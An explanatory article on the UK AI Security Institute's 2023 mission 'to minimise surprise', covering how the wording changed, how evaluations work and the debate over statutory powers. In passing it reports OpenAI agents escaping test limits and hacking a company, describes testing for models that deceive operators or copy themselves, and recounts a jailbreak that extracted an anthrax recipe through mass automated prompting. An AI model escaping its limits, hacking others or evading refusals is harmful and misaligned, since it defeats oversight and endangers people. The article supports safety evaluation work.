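# The UK AI Safety Institute's mission "to minimise surprise" from advances in AI

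## The mission statement, its origin and its replacement

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the UK government. Its staff test the most capable AI systems for ways they could do serious harm, and report their findings to ministers, officials and AI companies. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it in February 2025. Both names are abbreviated to AISI. At the founding, ministers gave the institute a one-sentence mission "to minimise surprise" from advances in AI. The institute replaced that mission within seven months, but people still quote it.

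The policy paper that founded the institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states: "Its mission is to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and ..." The sentence appears in the foreword by Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and again, word for word, under the heading "Mission and scope". Donelan presented the paper to Parliament as Command Paper 960. The publication record on GOV.UK, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* (2023), dates the paper to 2 November 2023 and lists an update on 17 January 2024. The sentence is the same in the print edition and on the updated web page, so the update does not appear to have changed it.

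### From Taskforce to institute

The paper came out on the second and last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments, AI companies and civil society groups discussed the risks of the most advanced AI. Sunak had announced the institute in a speech a week earlier, on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Accounts that date the announcement to the summit mix up the speech and the institute's launch.

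The institute continued an existing government taskforce under a new name and for a longer term. The government had announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts that it was called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023 and stayed on as chair of the institute. He recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that Donelan's department employed a single AI researcher at the time he became chair.

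Shortly before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its second progress report that its mission was to "build an AI research team that can evaluate risks at the frontier". This mission did not mention surprise, a word introduced in the Institute's founding paper. The team that took on the new mission had spent its first months on the earlier, more concrete one.

"Frontier" in that phrase means the leading edge of the technology at a given moment. *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, quotes the definition used for the summit: highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A system that met this test in 2023 will have dropped out of the category since. The founding paper treats "frontier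 AI" and "advanced AI" as the same thing and acknowledges that both terms are contested. It also includes narrow systems, which do one specific task, in the institute's scope if their potential for harm is high.

Evaluating such a system means methodically testing what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sets out the main techniques. The quickest uses software to put a bank of questions to a model and mark the answers. In another, staff give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding hidden text in a target computer system. Experts also probe models by hand, and human studies measure whether people do better at a task with an AI system than with an alternative such as an internet search. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for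 dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test of safeguards in which four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, but they then sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe.

A test that begins on launch day comes too late to reduce surprise, so the institute needs pre-release access, meaning a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. The leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce earlier in 2023, but ministers wrote in the founding paper only that they would seek the same for the institute. At Bletchley, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. By February 2024 the institute reported that this testing had begun.

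### Why "surprise"

Donelan's foreword begins with ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Donelan called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and wrote that "we were surprised by rapid and unexpected progress". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which shocked Americans who had taken their technical lead for granted. The comparison is loose, because a rival state built Sputnik, while Donelan attributed the surprise about AI to a technology "of our own creation".

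The mission statement comes four paragraphs later and reuses the vocabulary of that opening. "Surprised" becomes "surprise", and "rapid and unexpected progress" becomes "rapid and unexpected advances". Read together, the two sentences present the institute as a response to ChatGPT, which had caught people by surprise, and as a way to make such surprises less common. The main text of the founding paper puts the same idea more plainly, saying that the institute should keep Britain and other countries from being "caught off guard" as frontier AI advances.

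Donelan's "we" could mean the government, the public or the human race, so it is unclear who had been surprised. Sunak later added a more specific group, the heads of three leading AI companies. In his 2026 interview with The New York Times, the former prime minister traced the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By Sunak's account, they said that the technology was improving faster and faster and would deeply affect the state, employment and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak said.

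The institute's founder was recalling, three years later, what other people had thought, so the account doesn't establish that the word "surprise" in the mission statement came from that meeting. But it fits the foreword well and suggests a harder problem than the foreword does. If only officials had been surprised, ministers could have asked the developers what was coming. But if the developers hadn't seen it coming either, a government that wanted warning would have to do some of the measuring itself.

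According to the UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to get testing in place before powerful new models arrived. These models were expected in 2024, and their capabilities "may not be fully understood".

### "Minimise" or "prevent"

That press release says the body's mission is to "prevent surprise", not "minimise" it. The rest of the phrase, from "to the UK and humanity" onwards, matches the founding paper exactly. Some of the press repeated "prevent", so both versions are in circulation.

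By undertaking to minimise surprise rather than prevent it, the Institute accepted that some advances in AI would still be unexpected. If it had promised prevention, it would have failed the first time an AI system did something nobody expected. Under the actual wording, its success is a matter of how much surprise occurs and how serious the consequences are.

The evidence for "minimise" as the official wording is much stronger. The paper laid before Parliament uses it both times it states the mission, as does the GOV.UK page that published the paper. Donelan also used it in the letter to Baroness Stowell, which enclosed the founding paper and has the same date as the press release. The press release summarises the "new details" of that paper for journalists. Nothing suggests that ministers weighed the two verbs against each other, and most likely a press officer tightened the phrase.

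### How the wording changed

The institute used the sentence as its working mission for some months. A job notice dated 17 January 2024, in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, repeats it, and the institute's GOV.UK page still displayed it on 27 April 2024.

The institute's stated goal then shifted to measurement. On 20 May 2024, the day before a second international summit opened in Seoul, Hogarth published the *Fourth progress report* on what he called the institute's "brand-new website", separate from GOV.UK. He wrote that "The goal of the AI Safety Institute is to measure risks at the frontier", and described its core work as being able to assess those risks empirically to inform policymakers. In the same week, *The AI Safety Institute to open US office*, a news item from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), described a mission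 of measuring risks to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". This is the earliest known appearance of the new wording.

The first change therefore happened by the week of 20 May 2024. The January job notice is a safer lower limit than the 27 April page, because that page went on displaying the old sentence for years after the institute had dropped it. Within that window, the institute most likely rewrote the sentence when it launched its new website, though this is a guess.

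The mission statement was replaced while Sunak was still prime minister and Donelan still the responsible minister, so the change happened under the same government that wrote the original. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 inherited the new version.

No official explanation for the change has come to light. The nearest thing to one is *Our First Year*, an essay by the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, for its first anniversary in November 2024. Under the heading "Empirical Mission", they gave the mission as "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". They reasoned that if people worry that AI models might be used for cyber attacks, or might resist human control, "then let's measure that risk". They did not mention the earlier sentence or say what was wrong with it.

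The tone had changed as well. Donelan's foreword quotes the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Ilott and Leung began their account of the mission with "AI safety isn't sci-fi". Both lines are appeals to take the risks seriously, but by the time of the second, the institute had been running tests for a year and could point to more than speculation. Donelan had anticipated this change. Right after the mission statement and the plan for pursuing it, she promised to move the discussion "further towards the scientific and empirical", and each of the next two missions used one of those adjectives.

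The second change came after the institute was renamed. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change", which critics of the new emphasis on security dispute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He did not mention the 2023 mission in the letter.

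The second rewording came after the rename. A job advert under the new name, AI Security Institute, still used the phrase "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". At some later date the institute adopted its present mission, to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which was on its home page in October 2026. The word "scientific" may well come from Kyle's announcement and letter, which both referred to building up "a scientific basis of evidence" on the most serious risks.

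The first rewrite changed the mission much more than the second. The 2023 mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity, while in both later versions it was to give governments an understanding of the safety or risks of AI systems. The institute could fulfil either later version by giving a minister an excellent report, even if the next model surprised the public as much as ever. The second rewrite only replaced "empirical" with "scientific" and the safety of AI systems with the risks they pose.

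### The old sentence in circulation, and the institute's place in government

Quoting the surprise sentence as the institute's current mission is an understandable mistake, because GOV.UK never took the old page down when the wording changed. The page still displayed the 2023 mission on 7 January 2026, as did its companion, the AI Safety Institute's *About us*, on 7 February 2026. Both put the sentence in the present tense. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, has a copy of the main page, AI Safety Institute, with a notice directly above the superseded mission that the body is now called the AI Security Institute, yet the site's own summary presents that mission as current. An accurate statement uses the past tense and a date, as in "In November 2023 the institute's mission was to minimise surprise."

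The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from its founding. On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham's government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that it would divide that department's functions among other departments and move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Two days later a government press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, named the destination more narrowly as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. That unit also houses a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which works on AI strategy and adoption and is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023.

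By 18 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's current GOV.UK page stated that "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office". Four days later the *About* page on the institute's own website still placed it in the old department.

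## What "minimise surprise" means

The UK government's founding paper ends with a list of working definitions that covers "AI safety", "sociotechnical" and "evaluations", but not "surprise". The paper comes closest to defining it with the phrase "caught off guard", which matches the ordinary sense of something happening that people did not expect.

Surprise in this sense differs from novelty. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013), a review of how researchers use the two words, calls a thing novel if the observer has not met it before and surprising if it conflicts with what the observer expected. The first AI system to pass some test is always novel, but it does not surprise anyone who expected it. So a year of many firsts in AI would count against the institute only if people had not expected them.

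Sputnik, the comparison Donelan chose, shows that surprise depends heavily on whose expectations are considered. According to *The Sputnik surprise*, a short history by DARPA, the American defence research agency created in response to the launch, it was common knowledge that both superpowers were working on satellites for an international scientific project, but many Americans had never imagined that the Soviet Union would launch one first. The launch was presumably less of a shock to people who had followed the two programmes.

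Donelan named two beneficiaries, the UK and humanity. The institute can spare ministers a surprise by briefing them in private, but it has to publish to spare humanity one. In a follow-up paper that February, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it would publish only a selection of its results, holding back proprietary and sensitive material, and would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Those reasons are sensible, but they mean that a minister may learn of a capability well before the public does, in which case the institute would have fulfilled only half of its mission, taken literally.

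### Rapid and unexpected advances

An advance in AI can be "rapid" without being "unexpected". *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why AI developers often predict the speed of progress correctly but get the details wrong. A model's average error falls smoothly as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got it right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

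They also described abilities that stay hidden in a finished model until somebody asks for them. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. Testing can uncover hidden abilities like this, but it is much less useful for predicting which abilities will appear in a model that hasn't been trained yet.

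That is one reason why ministers were wise to write "minimise" and not "prevent". According to DARPA's *Strategic Vision*, that agency's original mission was the stronger one, "to prevent technological surprise", and the agency later added the aim of creating such surprise for America's adversaries. No known document links the two missions, and the agencies work very differently. DARPA funds breakthroughs, so it can hope to make them first, whereas the institute examines what companies have chosen to build. The institute's intended beneficiaries also include humanity, which leaves no room for surprising adversaries.

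### The means: tests, research and information

Straight after the mission statement, Donelan wrote that the institute would pursue it by developing "sociotechnical infrastructure". The founding paper uses "sociotechnical" to mean considering the technical and social sides of a problem together. For example, a model picks up bias from its training data, and that bias then affects people. Ministers did not define "infrastructure", but the rest of the paper suggests they meant tests, software tools, expert staff and channels for passing on what the institute learns.

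The idea had been around for some months. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called evaluation "critical governance infrastructure" and pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs and airliners all rely on ways of assessing the product. Jade Leung, a co-author then at OpenAI, later became the institute's chief technology officer.

Ministers gave the institute three functions to begin with: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and exchanging information. They expected the early evaluations to cover four areas:

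- Dual-use capabilities, which have legitimate uses but could also help people do harm. Examples are skills in hacking, chemistry, biology and mass persuasion.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions.
- System safety and security, which concerns how well a system's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them.
- Loss of control, meaning the risk that human overseers can no longer restrain a system. Tests would look for the ability to deceive operators, make copies of itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

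Testing before launch does not suit every area. Ministers accepted that societal impacts would partly need to be studied after release, using incident reports and data on how people use a system. They also worried that the abilities relevant to loss of control "may emerge unexpectedly", which makes this area the closest to the mission's wording.

The Institute intended its foundational research to make up for the limits of its tests. One proposed topic was the "evaluation-capability gap", where evaluators underestimate what a system can do. This gap is dangerous for a body trying to minimise surprise, because a reassuring result makes people less cautious. Other projects would develop tools for regulators or study safer ways to build AI.

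Information exchange matters because a test result that stays inside the institute reduces only the institute's own surprise. Ministers described large "insight gaps" between industry, governments, academics and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property can stop companies from sharing their findings with one another, so the institute offered to act as a trusted go-between for voluntary exchanges. Ministers also suggested a way for academics and the public to report harms from systems already in use.

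### An early warning system

Ministers expected that, as the science improved, evaluations would act as "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". The phrase comes from disaster management. *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations' disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard, communication of warnings, and preparedness to respond. If one fails, the whole system can fail.

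The institute's three functions cover the first two elements on that list and much of the third. Preparedness is mostly the responsibility of others. For example, a hospital has to secure its own computers, and a minister has to decide whether to act.

How early the warning comes depends on what the institute tests. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to start before training, by testing weaker models and forecasting what the planned model would do, and then to test at intervals during training. According to the UK government's press release, the institute's first task was only to test models before launch. By then the developer has usually built the model, and the warning concerns its release.

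### What the founding paper rules out

The institute is not a regulator. Under the founding paper, it does not decide what the rules on AI should be or designate any system as "safe", and it is not responsible for decisions to release one. Its evaluations have no pass mark, and a poor result does not oblige a company to do anything.

Ministers also acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a system's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work, and that there might be "fundamental limitations" in how well any evaluation can assess risk. In its follow-up paper, the AI Safety Institute called itself a "secondary check", gave no guarantee that its feedback to companies was accurate, and said it lacked the capacity to test every model. It would choose which models to test by their likely danger, judged partly by the computing power used to train them. A surprise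 could therefore come from a model the Institute had misjudged or from one it had not tested.

An institute without legal powers makes more sense as a first step than as a complete policy. The Center for AI Safety explained the new institutes through the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments need time to understand a technology before they regulate it, but the technology spreads and becomes harder to control while they wait. An institute that learns quickly shortens the wait, though that may not be enough without legal powers.

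### Less surprise and less harm

An accurate warning can prevent surprise without preventing harm. In an invented case, the institute forecasts that within a year AI models will let unskilled criminals break into hospital computer systems. It tells ministers and publishes a warning, and the forecast proves exactly right. The attacks surprise nobody who read the warning, but few hospitals had the money to replace their old software, so emergency departments across the country shut down and patients die.

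In the second case, a new chatbot can identify almost any bird from a clumsy written description of its song. Neither the developer nor the institute predicted this. Birdwatchers are delighted and no one is hurt. Judged by its mission statement, the institute did well in the first case and badly in the second.

Ministers did care about harm. They defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", and presumably thought that people who see a danger coming will act on it, as they often do. But the mission statement covers only understanding, and leaves prevention and mitigation to others.

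Forecasting what future models are likely to do is one way to reduce surprise, and testing what existing models can do is another. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* distinguishes the two, describing the institute's survey of its own test results as "not a prediction about the future".

Preparedness means having a response ready, and it can work without foresight. A hospital with offline copies of its records may survive a kind of attack that nobody predicted. Regulation changes what developers are allowed to do. A legal duty to announce new models in advance would reduce surprise, whereas a ban on selling hacking tools might reduce harm without making officials any less surprised.

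### Putting a number on surprise

Ministers set no measure of surprise in the founding paper, so it gives no way to tell how much would be too much. The aim could still be measured in principle. The following example is an illustration, not the institute's own method.

If an official gives an event a probability of p and the event then happens, its "surprisal" is log2(1/p) bits. An event given a probability of 100% has a surprisal of 0 bits, one given 50% has 1 bit, and one given 5% has about 4.3 bits.

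Statisticians use the same quantity, called the logarithmic score, to grade forecasters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) cites a 1952 paper on it by I. J. Good, the mathematician Donelan quoted on science fiction. The score counts whichever outcome occurs, including when something the forecaster expected doesn't happen. An official who gives every alarming capability a 95% chance will seldom be surprised by bad news, but incurs 4.3 bits of surprise each time a capability fails to appear. On average, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

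All this requires a starting list of events. A capability that nobody thought of has no recorded probability, and some of the most important surprises may be of that kind. Officials could add an entry for "something serious that is not on this list", but they would have to agree on what counted as serious.

Even with a good list, the measure doesn't account for how much an event matters. If officials had given the birdsong chatbot a 1% chance, its arrival would score 6.6 bits. The arrival of a model that could help a novice make a deadly virus, if given a 50% chance, would score 1 bit. The institute could give more weight to dangerous events, though somebody would have to choose the weights. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so the rule has to fit the purpose.

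A second weakness is that surprise can fall either because officials learn more or because the event itself becomes less uncertain. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a forecaster's expected score is the sum of the uncertainty in the event and the error in the forecast. Say a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of appearing this year, and officials put it at 5%. Their expected surprise is about 2.2 bits. Better evidence that moved them to 50% would reduce it to 1 bit, but no lower, because the event itself would still be uncertain. If the officials instead stayed at 5% and developers slowed down until the true chance was also 5%, expected surprise would fall to about 0.3 bits, even though the officials had learned nothing.

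The free energy principle, a theory on which living things act to keep their surprise low, raises a similar puzzle. Critics object that the ideal life would then be spent in a dark room. The reviewer of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book on the theory, replies that surprise is always relative to a creature's own model of the world, so an animal that expects light and food would find the dark room very surprising. This reply does not work for the mission statement, which concerns only surprise from advances in AI. If the advances stopped, a government that had counted on them might be surprised, but the institute would still have fulfilled its mission as worded. Ministers plainly did not want the advances to stop, since they hoped that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it.

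## Whether understanding and warning are enough

Ministers gave the institute the job of studying AI and warning about it, and left the response to others. The case for such a body depends on three claims:

1. Advances in AI caught governments out because they had too little technical knowledge of their own.
2. Testing AI models supplies that knowledge.
3. Governments that know more will act better and sooner.

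Ministers, AI developers or the institute's staff made each of these claims in writing, though no minister set out the argument in this form. Critics mostly accept that governments knew too little, but they doubt that governments can learn enough from testing models, or that a government without legal powers can do much with the results.

### The case for the mission

In the founding paper, the UK government argued that governments needed to understand AI "better than they do today" to make effective policy on it. Companies ran most tests of the most advanced models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers added that only governments can run tests on matters of national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's advice on making a weapon would work, a tester has to know how to make one.

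Sunak recalled that the pace of progress surprised even the developers. If so, ignorance in Whitehall can't fully explain why the government was surprised. But a department with only one AI researcher could still have done much better.

The UK government published endorsements with its launch press release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to the argument above, writing that "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models was critical to managing their risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected the institute to advance the science of measuring those risks, and Brad Smith of Microsoft applauded its "own testing capacity". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, wanted work on current problems as well as on "technology that does not yet exist". The German government was less enthusiastic, saying it was "interestedly taking notice".

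None of the endorsers repeated the mission statement or asked for the institute to have legal powers. Several ran companies whose models the institute would test, and they had little to lose by welcoming a body that could measure a model but not block it. Their statements are decent evidence that developers were willing to cooperate, but they only weakly support the view that measurement is enough.

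When Ilott and Leung wrote a year later, the institute had tested 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it. They wrote that its evaluations gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". This is a modest version of the claim that knowledge leads to action, since the institute leaves the decision to governments.

Few sources comment directly on the mission statement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Linkpost] Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, quotes it in full, but its enthusiasm is for the jobs, especially the chance for technical people to contribute to AI governance. Politicians tend to describe the institute's purpose in other words. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the government had founded the institute to build a scientific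 understanding of advanced AI, to work with developers before release and to "ground government action and policy in independent evidence". He did not use the word "surprise", though the statement concerned AI agents that had behaved in ways "their human operators had not anticipated".

### What testing a model can show

The most detailed early criticism came in May 2024 in *Safety first?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects society. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations, along with safety experts from fields such as pharmaceuticals. They concluded that testing a model is somewhat useful for exploring what it can do, but can't establish that the products people build on it are safe.

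Companies can game the tests, either by training a model on the questions or by choosing tests on which it does well. Small changes to a product can also override its safety features, so a company could give the institute one version of a model and the public another, which the researchers called a "bait-and-switch". Testers usually work through an interface that lets them send prompts and read the answers but not inspect the training data, so they can easily miss abilities nobody has thought to ask about.

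The Ada Lovelace Institute's most basic objection was that a model isn't safe or unsafe in itself, because its safety depends on the setting and on how people behave around it. A drug regulator knows roughly how patients will take a drug, but a general-purpose model might end up in a homework app or a benefits office. Later research by the institute supported the main conclusion. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed developers, outside evaluators and academics, and found evaluations useful but insufficient on their own.

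The institute replies that it never claimed otherwise. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'", in line with the limits ministers set in the founding paper.

I think that reply succeeds against part of the criticism.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was writing about assurance, meaning evidence good enough to justify calling a system safe for a stated use. A warning requires less evidence. If testers get a model to break into a computer network on its own, officials have learned something important, whatever product the model ends up in. Model tests are less useful for ruling out dangers, because they may miss an ability or the company may change the model later.

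The criticism is stronger where the surprise comes from how people use a model. Tests run before release are unlikely to reveal that lonely users will grow dependent on a chatbot, or that council staff will stop checking for its mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators and to study products the government was trying out, including their effects on the staff who used them.

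### Whether governments act on what they learn

Supporters can cite November 2026 as a case of a government acting on a warning. The institute briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter on the growing risks, and he then told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four guardrails, including human control of AI systems and independent checks on developers. The Budget had also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services.

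It is hard to tell how much the institute influenced this. Burnham had also just spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and was dealing with a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government suspected AI had enabled. The measures placed no new duty on AI developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, which they were free to decline.

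The Ada Lovelace Institute had predicted this weakness. Its researchers compared the arrangement to testing new drugs by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval, and argued that evaluation is "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a narrower point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It called the AI Safety Institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

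Some people can use a warning without any power over the developer, so "meaningless" is too strong. Hospitals can repair their software, and police can prepare for a new kind of fraud. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament about £115 million for two programmes that don't need a developer's permission. One is on AI and biological threats, and the other is to help government respond to incidents involving AI agents.

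Defences of this kind help least when a harm can be stopped effectively only at its source. The clearest case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can reliably recall after its release. If the institute warned ministers that such a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, they would have no legal means of preventing the developer from releasing it.

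Narayan (2026) defended the emphasis on expertise in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In Narayan's account, early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 the government created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors. The example shows why legal powers may fail without expertise, but it also suggests that expertise alone is not enough, since the inspectors had laws to enforce and the institute has none for frontier AI.

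### Future shocks, known harms and the change of name

Taken literally, the mission gives priority to future shocks over familiar harms. If everyone knows that a hiring tool discriminates, nobody is surprised when it does so again, so the institute could ignore the problem without failing in its mission.

Ministers intended a broader reading. Donelan acknowledged in her foreword that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today". The launch press release said the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, and the founding paper proposed tools for finding bias in training data. But a harm can be within the institute's scope and still get little attention. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that existing evaluation methods were particularly bad at assessing how AI affects minority communities.

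By November 2024 the institute was focusing particularly on "the gravest of risks", according to Ilott and Leung, though they also listed effects on society among the subjects of its tests. When the institute was renamed in February 2025, Kyle announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had therefore explicitly set aside a subject that it had promised at the launch to cover.

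Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said in the announcement that it had concentrated on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the removal of bias from its scope. Both had a point, because the institute had long given priority to severe risks, but it had previously only spent less time on bias and was now ruling it out.

In renaming the institute, the government favoured harms that police and security services deal with over those that equality law covers. That distinction describes the dispute better than one between future dangers and present harms, because Kyle's list of security risks included fraud and child sexual abuse, which were already happening. The new name made some present harms more central to the institute's work and others, especially discrimination, marginal.

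A defender could reply that other bodies are better placed to handle discrimination. The government broadly took this position in November 2026. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, ministers stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This division of work is reasonable if those regulators have the skills and money to test AI products, but otherwise the institute's narrower scope leaves a gap.

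Legislators face the same choice of priorities. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described them as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms AI has already caused, such as damage to mental health. A law on pre-release testing would do little for someone a benefits system had treated unfairly, nor would banning discrimination do much to contain a model that could attack power stations.

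### The promised statutory footing

A statutory footing is a basis in an Act of Parliament, but people who call for one don't always mean the same thing. The Act could simply make the institute permanent and independent of ministers, or it could also let the institute demand access to models or even block their release.

The Labour government promised the institute a statutory footing in its response to a Commons science committee report on AI. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. But they intended the statutory footing to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, which is much weaker than a power to block releases. Ilott and Leung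 welcomed the plan as a step towards "the power and independence" the institute needed.

ControlAI, a group that lobbies for stricter controls on advanced AI, proposed turning the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted it to have powers to obtain models, training data and documents, and to keep unsafe products off the market. Ada Lovelace researchers estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees on industry might help fund the AI Safety Institute.

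By early December 2026 the government had not delivered the statutory footing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. Twelve days later Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a national AI bill, and Business Quarter noted that the government had set no timetable for the bill.

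Pressure for legislation grew throughout 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company that summer, Chi Onwurah asked in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), an article for the political magazine The House, whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

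Ministers avoided a firm answer for most of the autumn. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the full range of interventions remained "under consideration". At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without permission, but that isn't a ban on training models.

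Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest refusal on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release, because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced ones. Officials reportedly feared that the institute could also lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made the same argument in 2024, describing the UK as a market of nearly 70 million people.

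The disagreement is mainly about bargaining power. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and they could delay a British launch if the rules were too demanding. No one knows how many would give up British customers to avoid a test. Voluntary access isn't secure either, since the White House interrupted it for 17 days that autumn without any change in British law.

Someone who cared only about minimising surprise might side with Reynolds, because if companies withheld their models from Britain, the institute would learn less about them, while criminals abroad could still use those models against British targets. But this worry applies mostly to powers over developers. It is a much weaker reason to oppose an Act that only made the institute permanent and independent, because such an Act would demand nothing of AI companies.

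Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, proposed making the institute less dependent on early access to models. They judged the institute "highly effective" so far and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they thought it could no longer count on companies' goodwill. They suggested that it also help build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems. The institute would help set requirements for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify firms that met them.

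This would bring the institute closer to the assurance that the Ada Lovelace Institute found missing in 2024, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the AI Safety Institute's mandate. The change would not give anyone the power to stop a release, but the government could refuse to buy AI systems that certified firms had not checked. Developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate even without a new law.

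## How well the institute has foreseen advances since 2023

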